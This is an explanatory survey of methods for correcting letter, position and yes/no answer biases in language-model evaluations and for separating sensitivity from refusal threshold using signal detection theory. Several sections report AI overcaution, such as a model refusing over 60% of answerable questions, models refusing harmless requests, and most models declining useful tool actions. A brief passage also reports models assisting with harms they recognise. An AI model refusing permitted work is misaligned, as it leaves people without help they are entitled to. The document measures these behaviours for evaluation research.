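| PriDe | Average log-probability of each letter as the options rotate | About 5% of the test, without known answers | 15% more for four-option questions |
| Batch calibration | Average probability of each answer over many questions | About ten or more, without known answers | None |
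| RBCorr | Average log-probability of each answer over a balanced set | About 100, with known answers | None beyond those questions |

### Content-free prompts

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They gave GPT-3 a few film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", followed by the input "N/A". A model with no default preference would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, they averaged each label's probability over three such inputs ("N/A", a placeholder for a missing word, and an empty string), then divided the label's probability on later inputs by that average.

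The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, depending on the task. For one prompt, calling a review positive only above a probability of 0.68, instead of 0.50, would have given 94% accuracy. The model could already tell positive reviews from negative ones, but its default preference for "positive" obscured this. The choice of content-free input also matters. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the input and 79.4% with "the man."

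An input meant to be empty can still carry meaning. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examined a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, and the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other. Treating the resulting probabilities as the model's default, and dividing its answer probabilities by them, lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

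Bhatt and Ivanova found a similar failure on MMLU. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by 9.5 to 14 points. The instruction-tuned version lost less than two points in every subject group. They measured bias as half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model gives each answer and how often that answer is correct, so a bias of 0 means the two match. On the science questions, calibration raised the base version's bias from 0.15 to 0.52.

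### Rotating the options of a few questions

A safer way to remove content is to let it cancel. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, showed how much accuracy can depend on the letter. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 53.1% of MMLU questions correctly as printed, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. Their correction, PriDe, has four steps:

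1. Ask a small share of the questions, such as 5%, in every rotation of the options.
2. For each of these questions, average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. Each option has then been behind each letter once, so content adds the same amount to every letter's average.
3. Turn the averages back into probabilities that sum to one, and average these over the sampled questions.
4. Ask every other question once and divide its probabilities by the result.

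For a question with K options, if p_r(i) is the probability of letter i in rotation r, steps 2 and 3 give

p₀(i) ∝ exp( (1/K) Σ_r ln p_r(i) ).

With four options, PriDe takes an average of 5% × 4 + 95% × 1 = 1.15 passes per question, compared with 4 for rotating every question. Zheng and colleagues measured bias by grouping questions by the letter of the correct answer and taking the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. On ARC, a set of science questions, PriDe reduced this by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points, on average across 20 models. Rotating every question reduced bias by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7, so PriDe achieved most of the reduction in bias but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy.

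In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied PriDe to six newer models on four datasets. Accuracy rose in 19 of the 24 model-dataset combinations. The largest gain was from 67.3% to 83.0%, and the largest loss was 0.6 percentage points.

PriDe keeps the letters in alphabetical order, so it removes the combined effect of letter and position. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of this effect to the letters, because the bias fell sharply in most models when they removed the letters but hardly changed when they shuffled them. The more recent comparison on legal questions found that position mattered more, so which one matters more may depend on the model or the task.

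### Averaging over a set of questions

Batch calibration needs no special prompts. For M questions, the default is the average probability of each answer,

p₀(i) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(i),

and the evaluator can update it as more answers arrive. Zhou and colleagues found that about ten questions were enough for strong results. Over 13 classification tasks, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. The larger PaLM 2-L rose from 75.2% to 81.1% with batch calibration and to 77.8% with contextual calibration. Batch calibration does require the questions to be available together. For this reason, *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it to locate a bias and does not recommend it as a fix for deployed systems.

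Batch calibration also assumes that the correct answers are spread fairly evenly. If 90% of the correct answers are "no", a well-informed model will give "no" an average probability near 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 treats its knowledge as a habit. Zhang and colleagues warn that their version lowers accuracy in such cases. They divide by p₀(i)^0.75, which removes only part of the default. They chose the exponent using questions with known answers.

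RBCorr addresses the problem by estimating the default on about 100 questions whose correct answers are evenly spread. Each answer's score is its log-probability minus its average log-probability on those questions:

score(i) = ln p(i) − mean of ln p(i) over the balanced set.

The model's answer is the one with the highest score. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open-weight models. The largest gain in their detailed results came from base Llama 3.1 8B on yes/no questions about short passages, where accuracy rose from 59.0% to 87.9% and bias fell from 0.41 to 0.01. On the other three yes/no datasets, the same model gained 7 to 12 points. Hasan and colleagues had suggested that calibration could often remove the yes/no biases they observed, and these results support that suggestion for questions with known answers. On MMLU, where bias was already small, accuracy changed by less than a point.

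The instruction-tuned version of the model started with less bias than the base version on all ten datasets (0.13 compared with 0.41 on the passage questions), so post-training reduced that bias, at least in this pair.

### Why correcting the default leaves answers unstable

Ok and colleagues tested two corrections on 41 models. One divided each letter's probability by the model's default for that letter, estimated either with PriDe or as an average over questions. The other, a form of counterbalancing, multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. Both roughly halved how much accuracy depended on the letter of the correct answer. But counterbalancing removed about a third of the cases in which a model changed its answer when the options rotated, while dividing by the default removed almost none and only spread the changed answers more evenly over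 the letters.

If the default were the same for every question, dividing by it would have removed these changes too, so much of the sensitivity to order must differ from question to question. Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence when they averaged log-probabilities over all rotations of 20-option questions. This averaging would remove the effect of order completely if each position multiplied an option's probability by a fixed factor. Reversing the list still changed 14% of answers on one task and 18% on another, compared with about 33% on both before averaging.

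A corrected default is therefore more useful for totals over many questions than for individual answers. Ok and colleagues found that applying both corrections reduced both problems. They also found that counterbalancing made answers more stable partly because the model settled on the same wrong option, which an evaluator could not detect on a question with no right answer.

### Value questions without right answers

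A correction may leave part of a habit in place or remove part of a real preference. On a knowledge test, the evaluator can usually detect either mistake from the accuracy. On a value test, the evaluator sees only that the answers have become more even, which could mean the correction removed a habit or a real preference.

Suppose a model favours the cautious option in a set of two-option dilemmas by odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. It also has a default preference that doubles the odds of whichever option is labelled A. If the cautious option is always labelled A, the two effects multiply to odds of 4 to 1, and the model gives A a probability of 0.80 in every dilemma. Batch calibration treats the full 0.80 as the default and divides it out, which leaves 0.50 and makes the model look undecided when it actually favours caution.

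If the cautious option is A in half of the dilemmas and B in the other half, the model gives A a probability of 0.80 in the first half. In the second half, its preference for caution and its default toward A cancel out, so it gives A a probability of 0.50.

| Set of dilemmas | Observed probability of A | Estimated default for A | Corrected probability of caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution is always A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
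| Caution is A in half and B in half | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 in both halves |

The estimate of 0.67 comes from averaging the log-odds, (ln 4 + ln 1)/2 = ln 2, as PriDe and RBCorr would. Batch calibration averages the probabilities instead, which gives a default of 0.65 and corrected values of 0.68 and 0.65. These results are close enough for most purposes.

The set must also be balanced so that the model's preference for caution is, on average, as strong in the dilemmas where caution is A as in those where it is B. Suppose a model with no default for either letter favours caution by 3 to 1 in the first group but by only 1.5 to 1 in the second. The calculation would wrongly give a default of 1.41 to 1 in favour of A. The evaluator can avoid this by presenting every dilemma once with caution as A and once with caution as B. PriDe does this automatically because it rotates the options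 within each question, which makes it the safest of the four methods for value questions with lettered options.

Because rotation is not enough for yes/no answers, the evaluator needs a reworded version of each question, so that "yes" supports caution in half of the set and opposes it in the other half. RBCorr can then use this balance instead of its balance of correct answers. The estimated default for "yes" will still include both answer-word bias and verdict attachment.

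Content-free prompts are the riskiest choice for value questions. Suppose an evaluator asks "Is this action acceptable?" with "N/A" in place of the action, and the model assigns "no" a probability of 0.80. For a real action, it assigns "no" 0.70. Dividing each answer's probability by its "N/A" probability and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives "yes" 0.63. This correction is right if the 0.80 reflects a preference for the word "no". But it may instead reflect a reasonable judgement not to approve an unknown action, in which case the correction removes some of the caution the test was meant to measure. The model might also ask for the missing description, which would give "yes" and "no" a low combined probability.

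An evaluator can still test a correction on value questions by applying it to both arrangements of dilemmas that were not used to estimate the default. In the unbalanced example, correcting with the mistaken default of 0.80 gives caution a probability of 0.50 when it is option A. When caution is option B, the correction turns the model's even split into 0.80 for caution. The two results would match if the corrected answer no longer depended on the arrangement, so the gap between them shows that the default is wrong.

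### Reusing a default on other prompts, datasets and models

Bhatt and Ivanova's results are evidence against estimating the default on knowledge questions, where accuracy can confirm it, and then applying it to value questions. They borrowed defaults from other datasets, models and prompt formats, changing one of these at a time. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction that the target's own default achieved. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and 10% of those between models or between prompt formats. On average, a default borrowed from another model or prompt format made bias slightly worse than no correction did.

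Zheng and colleagues were more optimistic, finding that PriDe's estimates of a model's defaults transferred reasonably well between MMLU's subject areas and ARC, with a small loss of accuracy when the subjects were far apart. The findings are compatible, because Zheng and colleagues kept the same model and prompt format and moved only between four-option exam questions. They also found that defaults changed with the prompt. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model was biased against C when the prompt contained no worked examples, but towards it when there were five.

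Further training also changes the default. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on questions with either two or ten options and tested them on ten-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly. Training on two options made the models choose A and B too often, while training on ten brought their choices close to even. An evaluator should therefore estimate the default again for every model version, prompt format and type of question, which with PriDe requires rotating the options in a few dozen questions.

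### When the provider hides the probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, so Zheng and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer probabilities by sampling 100 answers to each prompt and calculating each letter's share. On MMLU, PriDe reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across letters from 5.5 points to 2.8 and raised accuracy from 67.2% to 68.0%.

When a model's probabilities are hidden, they can be estimated by sampling, but counterbalancing is usually the better choice. Sampling removes most of PriDe's efficiency advantage. For 1,000 four-option questions, PriDe with 100 samples per prompt takes 115,000 answers, while asking every question in four rotations, five times each, takes 20,000 and needs no estimate of the default. The sampled shares are also imprecise. With 100 samples, a share near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and a letter that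 never appears has a share of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. The evaluator can add a small count to every letter, but the result for rare letters then depends on the count chosen. If a model answers "B" 100 times out of 100, dividing by any non-zero default still leaves B with all of the probability.

### Training a model to answer consistently

Developers can also try to remove the habit from the model itself. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The adapted version, PA-GRPO, pools responses to the same question with its answer options in different orders. For four options, it uses the four rotations and one full reversal. Each response gains or loses a point for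 correctness and another for whether it matches the most common choice in the pool, with small adjustments for length and format.

One experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Training raised the share of pairs on which it made the same choice in both orders from 25% to 88%. Ordinary GRPO, with no reward for consistency, reached 81%, so most of the improvement came from training on the task. The consistency was partly specific to the kind of swap used in training. On another set of paired replies, the trained model was consistent 87% of the time when labels and order changed together, as in training, but 63% when only the labels changed and 67% when only the order did.

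This training may suit a developer who wants a more reliable product, but it doesn't help an evaluator measure an existing model, because the trained model is a different one. The problem is worse for value questions, which have no correct answer, so the training can only reward matching the most common choice. If a model chooses honesty over loyalty 55% of the time, this reward pushes that share towards 100%. The evaluator would then find a firm preference that the training had created.

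Rewarding a position-locked model could even create a preference that comes only from the choice of orders. Across the four rotations and the reversal, the option that was originally last comes first twice, and each of the others comes first once. A model that always picks the first option will therefore choose the originally last one most often, and the training will reward it for choosing that option, regardless of its content.

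## Separating the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to say yes or refuse

When the test cases have known answers, signal detection theory can separately measure how well a model's answers distinguish two kinds of case and how readily the model says yes, acts or refuses. *Beyond detection rate*, a primer for research on attention, traces the theory to the study of the human senses.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

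Suppose every request gives a model some amount of evidence of harm, x. Harmful requests give more on average than harmless ones, but their values of x overlap. The model refuses whenever x exceeds its threshold. Refusing a harmful request is a hit and answering one is a miss. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm and answering one is a correct rejection. The model refuses a share H of harmful requests and a share FA of harmless ones.

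The standard version of the theory gives the evidence a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. Take that spread as the unit and put zero halfway between the two averages. Harmless requests then average −d'/2, harmful ones average +d'/2, and the model refuses above c. This gives

H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c).

Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both equations and then subtracting or adding them gives

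d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2.

The sensitivity d' is the distance between the two groups. The threshold c is negative for a model that refuses on little evidence and positive for one that needs a lot. Here are two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 80% |
| Harmless requests refused | 30% | 9.2% |
| z(H) | 1.64 | 0.84 |
| z(FA) | −0.52 | −1.33 |
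| Sensitivity d' | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Threshold c | −0.56 | +0.24 |

Models A and B have the same sensitivity, but a safety test made up only of harmful requests would put model A 15 points ahead, and a test of needless refusals would put model B 21 points ahead. Overall accuracy also depends on the threshold. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests, model A is right 82.5% of the time and model B 85.4%, entirely because their thresholds differ.

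The same calculation shows whether a change in training helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose model B's refusals of harmful requests rise from 80% to 95%. If its refusals of harmless requests also rise, from 9.2% to 30%, only the threshold has moved. If they stay at 9.2%, d' has risen to 2.97.

*RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they receive can't support an answer. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Its d' was therefore at most about 1.5, with a threshold near −1.

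If a model refuses every harmful request, z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is to calculate H as (hits + 0.5)/(harmful requests + 1) and to adjust the false-alarm rate the same way.

### What system prompts change

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly affect a model's readiness to refuse. They used eight kinds of prompt, each prioritizing one behavior, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. Each kind came in three levels of detail and three wordings. They gave ten open-weight models 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt, and gave three frontier models a small subset.

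The table gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Effect on the threshold | Effect on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of prompt | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Level of detail | 0.188 | 0.014 (not significant) |
| Which model | 0.942 | 0.914 |

The average threshold for refusing was 0.30 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first. All 13 models had a lower threshold with the refusal-first prompts. At the study's average d' of about 2.37, a model would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones at the lower threshold, compared with 74% and 4% at the higher one.

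Eta squared measures each effect relative to the noise in its own measure. In raw size, the threshold effect is still a bit more than twice as large as the effect on d'. The largest difference in d' that the paper reports between kinds of prompt is 0.21 (2.46 against 2.25), which moves z(H) and z(FA) by only about 0.10 each. The change in the threshold, c, is 0.25, which moves both by 0.25.

The results for the frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rest on 28 to 30 requests each. The set that all 13 models shared had 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests, so a single borderline unsafe request can shift the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The correction for extreme rates also depends on sample size, so a model that made no errors in one pass would get a d' of 3.57 on the 28 requests but 6.02 on the full 850. Restricting every model to the shared set did not change the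 main pattern (0.215 for the threshold and 0.060 for sensitivity). The small samples therefore weaken the rankings of the frontier models more than the conclusion about prompts.

A refusal-based d' doesn't directly measure whether a model recognises harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth sort responses only into refusals and non-refusals, so safe advice in reply to a harmful request counts as a miss. These responses are also hard to classify. On a sample of 105 frontier responses, a human rater agreed with the automatic labels 69% of the time, and most disagreements involved safe help. Models may also recognise a harm and assist anyway. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), models that identified a harm as wrong still gave guidance in 4% of trafficking cases and 79% of surveillance cases. A low d' on surveillance requests could therefore come from willingness to help rather than failure to recognise the harm.

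Some refusals come from a classifier on the provider's side rather than from the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on one set of harmless but risky-looking prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, such a classifier blocked 17.4% and the model wrote refusals to a further 6.2%. An evaluation of the product should count both, but an estimate of the model's own threshold for refusing should use only the refusals the model wrote.

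### A fixed scale for the readiness to act

The threshold c has no fixed zero across tests, because it is a distance from the midpoint of whatever cases the evaluator chose. Dong, Hu and colleagues built the question set FLIPACT, which they describe in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, to supply a fixed scale for decisions about using tools. Each question describes a physical state, a goal of returning it to normal and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The state is a whole number v, with normal at 0. The tool pushes it in direction δ (+1 or −1) by μ steps. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool brings the state:

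ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|.

"Yes" is correct when ΔU is above zero. One set of four questions concerns the air in a room:

| State of the room | Humidifier (wets by 2) | Industrial dehumidifier (dries by 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry (v = −2) | yes, ΔU = +2 | no, ΔU = −3 |
| Dangerously wet (v = +3) | no, ΔU = −2 | yes, ΔU = +3 |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do and what the room needs. Only the state of the room changes, and the correct answer changes with it. A model that knows what a humidifier is for but ignores the room's state gives the same answer in both rows. Language models annotated the tools' properties, but a rule computed every correct answer.

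For each of 44 open models, Dong and colleagues fitted the chance of a "yes" as

P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)).

The slope a corresponds to sensitivity. The threshold is the crossing point τ, where the fitted chance of a "yes" is one half. A positive τ means the model answers "yes" less often than the rule warrants. Qwen3-8B has a = 0.44 and τ = +2.78. Its fitted chance of a "yes" is 42% when the tool clearly helps (ΔU = +2) and 11% when it clearly harms (ΔU = −2), so the model can tell the cases apart to some degree but usually declines to act in both.

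Of the 21 models without reasoning whose crossing point could be determined, 18 were reluctant in this sense. Within a family, larger models were generally more sensitive, but size did not determine the threshold. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10.

The fitted curve is smoother than the behaviour it summarises. The median model said "yes" to 13% of questions at ΔU = −1, 40% at 0, 43% at +1 and 46% at +3. Models responded to whether a tool pushed in the right direction, but hardly at all to how much it helped. In 9 of the 21 models the "yes" rate never reached one half, so their τ marks where the fitted curve reaches a level that the data never did. τ's sign and its rank among models are more reliable than its exact value.

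### Reluctance to act or a preference for "no"

A high τ can mean that a model needs strong evidence before it endorses an action, or merely that it tends to say "no". To tell these apart, Dong and colleagues also gave 16 models three reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", recoded the answers as acting or not acting, and fitted the curve again. The two crossing points work like a flip pair:

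τ(ordinary) = τd + b

τ(reversed) = τd − b.

Half the sum of the two crossing points is τd, the threshold on the evidence, and half their difference is b, the preference for "no". Qwen3.5-27B had a crossing point of +3.07 under the ordinary wording and an average of −3.41 under the reversed ones, which gives τd = −0.17 and b = 3.24. The model looks very cautious under the ordinary wording, but it has almost no reluctance to act once the preference for "no" is removed.

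| Model | Ordinary wording | Threshold on the evidence (τd) | Preference for "no" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +3.57 | −0.42 | +3.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.37 | +0.32 | +3.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| Phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

All 16 models looked reluctant under the ordinary wording. Four of them, the three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, left the reluctant group because their stance reversed with the wording, and their apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for "no". The other 12 kept a positive threshold on the evidence and stayed in the group, but for three of these (Qwen3-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma 3 12B) that placement is uncertain because most or all of the fits for the reversed wording failed.

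As in any yes/no flip pair, b combines the word "no" with the negative verdict. A result from the decision model JEV suggests that reluctance can exist without any answer word. JEV returns the probability that a statement is true and writes no text. Its crossing point was +1.35, and its estimated b was −0.20 with an error of 0.24, as the method should give for a model that has no word to prefer.

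### Moving the threshold on purpose

If sensitivity and threshold are separate properties, an intervention should be able to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tested this with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. They took the vector from activations that predicted the model's own "yes" and "no" answers, then applied it on When2Call, a set of requests, only some of which warrant calling a tool. Steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's tool-call rate from 37% to 55% and moved its threshold, c, from +0.39 to −0.13. Its sensitivity, d', stayed fairly steady, but this is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because the researchers chose only among steering strengths that kept d' within 25% of its original value.

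They then trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, a form of distillation, and tested the trained models on FLIPACT questions held out from training.

| Model | Crossing point τ before and after | Slope a before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 → −2.11 | 0.47 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 → +0.86 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +2.17 → +0.30 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 → +0.19 | 0.59 → 0.42 |

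No slope changed significantly. For Mistral-Small-24B, this may reflect an imprecise estimate as much as a stable slope, since the slope fell by more than a quarter with an error of 0.10. Results on five other benchmarks are firmer evidence of stability, because every change in a threshold-free measure of sensitivity was equivalent to zero within 0.02. Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised the slopes by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and brought the thresholds close to zero as well.

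The reversed wordings again show that an apparent change in "threshold" can be partly or entirely a preference for "yes". After distillation, Qwen3-8B endorsed acting 30 points more often under the ordinary wording and 11 points less often under the reversed ones. Roughly 20 points of the shift were therefore a new preference for "yes", and about 9 were readiness to act. In Gemma 3 12B, the shift was entirely a preference for "yes". Distillation also had a broader effect on both models. On two benchmarks that don't use "yes" as an answer, they moved slightly further towards acting than copies trained only to favour "yes".

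### Checking for equal spread

The formulas for d' and c assume that the evidence varies equally in both groups. If it doesn't, moving the threshold changes the calculated d' even when the model's ability to tell the cases apart stays the same. Let s be the spread of the evidence in the "no" cases divided by its spread in the "yes" cases. The calculated d' then changes by

Δd' = 2 × (1 − s)/(1 + s) × Δc.

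For example, after distillation, Qwen3-8B's c fell by 1.99 and its d' rose by 0.72 on QuestBench, which tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve. The threshold shift accounts for nearly all of this apparently large gain in discernment. Given the model's s of 1.42 on this benchmark before distillation, the formula predicts that the shift alone would raise d' by 0.69.

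An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving each case a graded score, such as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The AUC (area under the curve) is then the probability that a randomly chosen case whose correct answer is "yes" scores higher than one whose correct answer is "no". It is 0.5 for a model that can't tell the cases apart and 1 for a model that ranks them perfectly, regardless of the model's threshold for saying "yes". Qwen3-8B's AUC on QuestBench fell by only 0.01.

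In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) converts the AUC into a sensitivity with d' = √2 × z(AUC). The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and in 23 of 36 conditions they gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Hits and false alarms reveal little about such a model, but its graded scores can still show whether it ranks the texts correctly or even in the wrong order. To test directly whether sensitivity and threshold are separate, Laubrock also told the models that AI had written 20% or 80% of the texts. The higher figure moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, while sensitivity stayed about the same.

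When a provider doesn't share the model's probabilities, the evaluator can run the same cases under several prompts, from permissive to strict, and plot z(H) against z(FA). If the two distributions have equal spreads and the prompts move only the threshold, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. A different slope or a curve is a reason not to rely on a single d'.

### How the choice of cases changes both numbers

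Sensitivity depends on both the model and the set of cases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that current models refused 0.4–2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set for detecting needless refusals, but 15–45% of those in the newer FalseReject. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones in an easy set would have d' = 3.34 and c = +0.39. If the same model refuses 30% of the harmless requests in a hard set, it would have d' = 1.81 and c = −0.38 there, so it would appear slow to refuse with the easy set and quick to refuse with the hard one. Comparisons between models, or between versions of one model, therefore need identical cases.

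Thresholds measured on a fixed evidence scale do not carry over to other benchmarks either. Across 18 models, FLIPACT's slope correlated at 0.67 to 0.70 with d' (the ability to tell cases apart) on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. Its crossing point had almost no correlation with c (the readiness to say yes) on three of the four, and the positive correlation on the remaining one depended on three models.

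A model's threshold can also depend on which answers it is allowed to give. When JEV judged whether a tool call was right on When2Call, its threshold was −1.15, meaning it was very ready to act. When it could also choose to ask the user a question, its threshold was +0.02. An evaluator who offers only "act" and "don't act" may therefore conclude that a model is eager to act when it would have asked for clarification if given the option.

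### Why temperature is not a clean threshold control

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, with lower temperatures concentrating probability on the most likely tokens. It doesn't change the model's underlying scores for each token, so one might expect it to move the threshold and leave sensitivity unchanged, as a change in rewards does for a person in a perception experiment. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, registered that prediction in advance and tested it on three small models, using 168,000 answers to factual questions at seven temperatures.

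Here the two kinds of case were the model's correct and incorrect answers, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the words in each answer. The threshold moved steadily with temperature, as predicted, but sensitivity also changed. The AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures. Accuracy fell as temperature rose, and for the base version of Llama 3 8B it dropped from 59% to 34% on one set of questions.

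Raising the temperature changed which answers the models wrote, and therefore which answers there were to sort into correct and incorrect. It also spread out the log-probabilities used as evidence. It did not make the models better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in any useful sense. In a perception experiment, the stimulus stays the same when the rewards change, but here changing the temperature altered the stimulus. The automatic scoring often marked correct answers as wrong, so the absolute values are rough, but the rise appeared in all three models and on both sets of questions.

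In this study, a cautious system prompt barely moved the threshold but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Gupta and Tanwisuth found the opposite pattern for refusals, so a prompt's effect on one task is a poor guide to its effect on another. Evaluators comparing two settings should use the same cases and report sensitivity for both, even when the change was meant to affect only caution.

### When the threshold is the result

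In a test of deployed behaviour, the threshold is part of the result, and whether it is a good one depends on how bad each of the two errors is. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes how rewards shift a monkey's threshold too, so that it gives the better-rewarded answer more often.

Under the equal-spread model, evidence x multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by e^(d'x). Suppose a share p of requests is harmful, and answering a harmful request costs k times as much as refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when kp × e^(d'x) exceeds 1 − p, which puts the best threshold at

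c = ln( (1 − p)/(kp) ) / d'.

If one request in a hundred is harmful, model B's threshold of +0.24 is right when missing a harmful request is about 60 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Model A's threshold of −0.56 is right when it is about 330 times as bad. The two models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones equally well, but their thresholds suit different weightings of these errors, which matters when choosing which model should answer questions about explosives or medicines.

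For the same reason, no single direction of change helps in every case. Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting and tested them on five benchmarks. Balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When they instead used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, it fell in only one.

A developer may also want to know whether a model adopts the threshold it is given. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) told open models the probability that their answer was correct and the minimum probability at which they should give it. When that minimum rose by 0.40, the effective thresholds of the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and those of the Tulu 3 models fell. An instruction to answer only when sure would have had much less effect on these models than its author intended.

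### Why the cases need known answers

Hits and false alarms can be counted only after someone has labeled the cases. Wrong labels make a model look less sensitive than it is. If a tenth of the labels in each group are wrong, a model that sorts every case correctly gets H = 0.90 and FA = 0.10, for a d' of 2.56. A model whose standard of harm is clear but differs from the evaluator's also gets a low d', even if it sorts requests very consistently.

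Computing the answers by rule means that no annotator has to judge each question, but choosing the rule still requires judgement. FLIPACT counts a tool that overshoots slightly, such as an ice bath for something slightly hot, as a "no", because it leaves the state no closer to normal. Models accepted such tools about as often as helpful ones. The models may be wrong, or the rule's cutoff may be debatable. All the questions at ΔU = 0 were of this type, so the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

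An evaluator can sometimes use the model's own behaviour as the known answer. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request. A predicted refusal counts as a hit if the model does refuse and a false alarm if it complies, so d' measures how well the model predicts its own refusals, without anyone having to decide what is harmful. Moral dilemmas usually have no agreed answer and no later behaviour to compare with. An evaluator can still use flip pairs on them to separate a model's stance from its habits, but cannot calculate a d' for its moral judgement.

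## Letting the model answer in its own words or reason first

The corrections described so far keep a closed set of answers and remove the habits that come with it. An evaluator can also change the answer format. A model that writes "I would report the error" has no letter or "yes" to favour, and a model that reasons first may decide what to do before it picks a letter. But the evaluator has to classify free text, a neutral option makes it easy for the model to hedge, and reasoning can change the judgement the evaluator wants to measure.

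### First-token choices and written answers

Early tests of models' opinions mostly asked multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the option letters at the first token of the reply. This method misses cases where the assistant opens with "Sure" or a refusal instead of a letter.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the most probable letter for a model's first token differed from the option chosen in its written reply. They put 414 opinion questions, each in ten shuffled orders, to six assistants of the time. The two answers differed on 66.2% of questions for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion version. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but not all. The first token was also easy to sway. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the larger model's most probable letter was C about 85%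 of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

Written answers were more consistent across the shuffled orders in five of the six models. Refusals may explain part of this, because a model that declines in every order counts as perfectly consistent. The smallest Llama model gained the most consistency, and it also refused the most, up to 51% of the time. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), again found written answers more robust, except in the one model whose first token usually matched its text, where the two methods were about equally robust.

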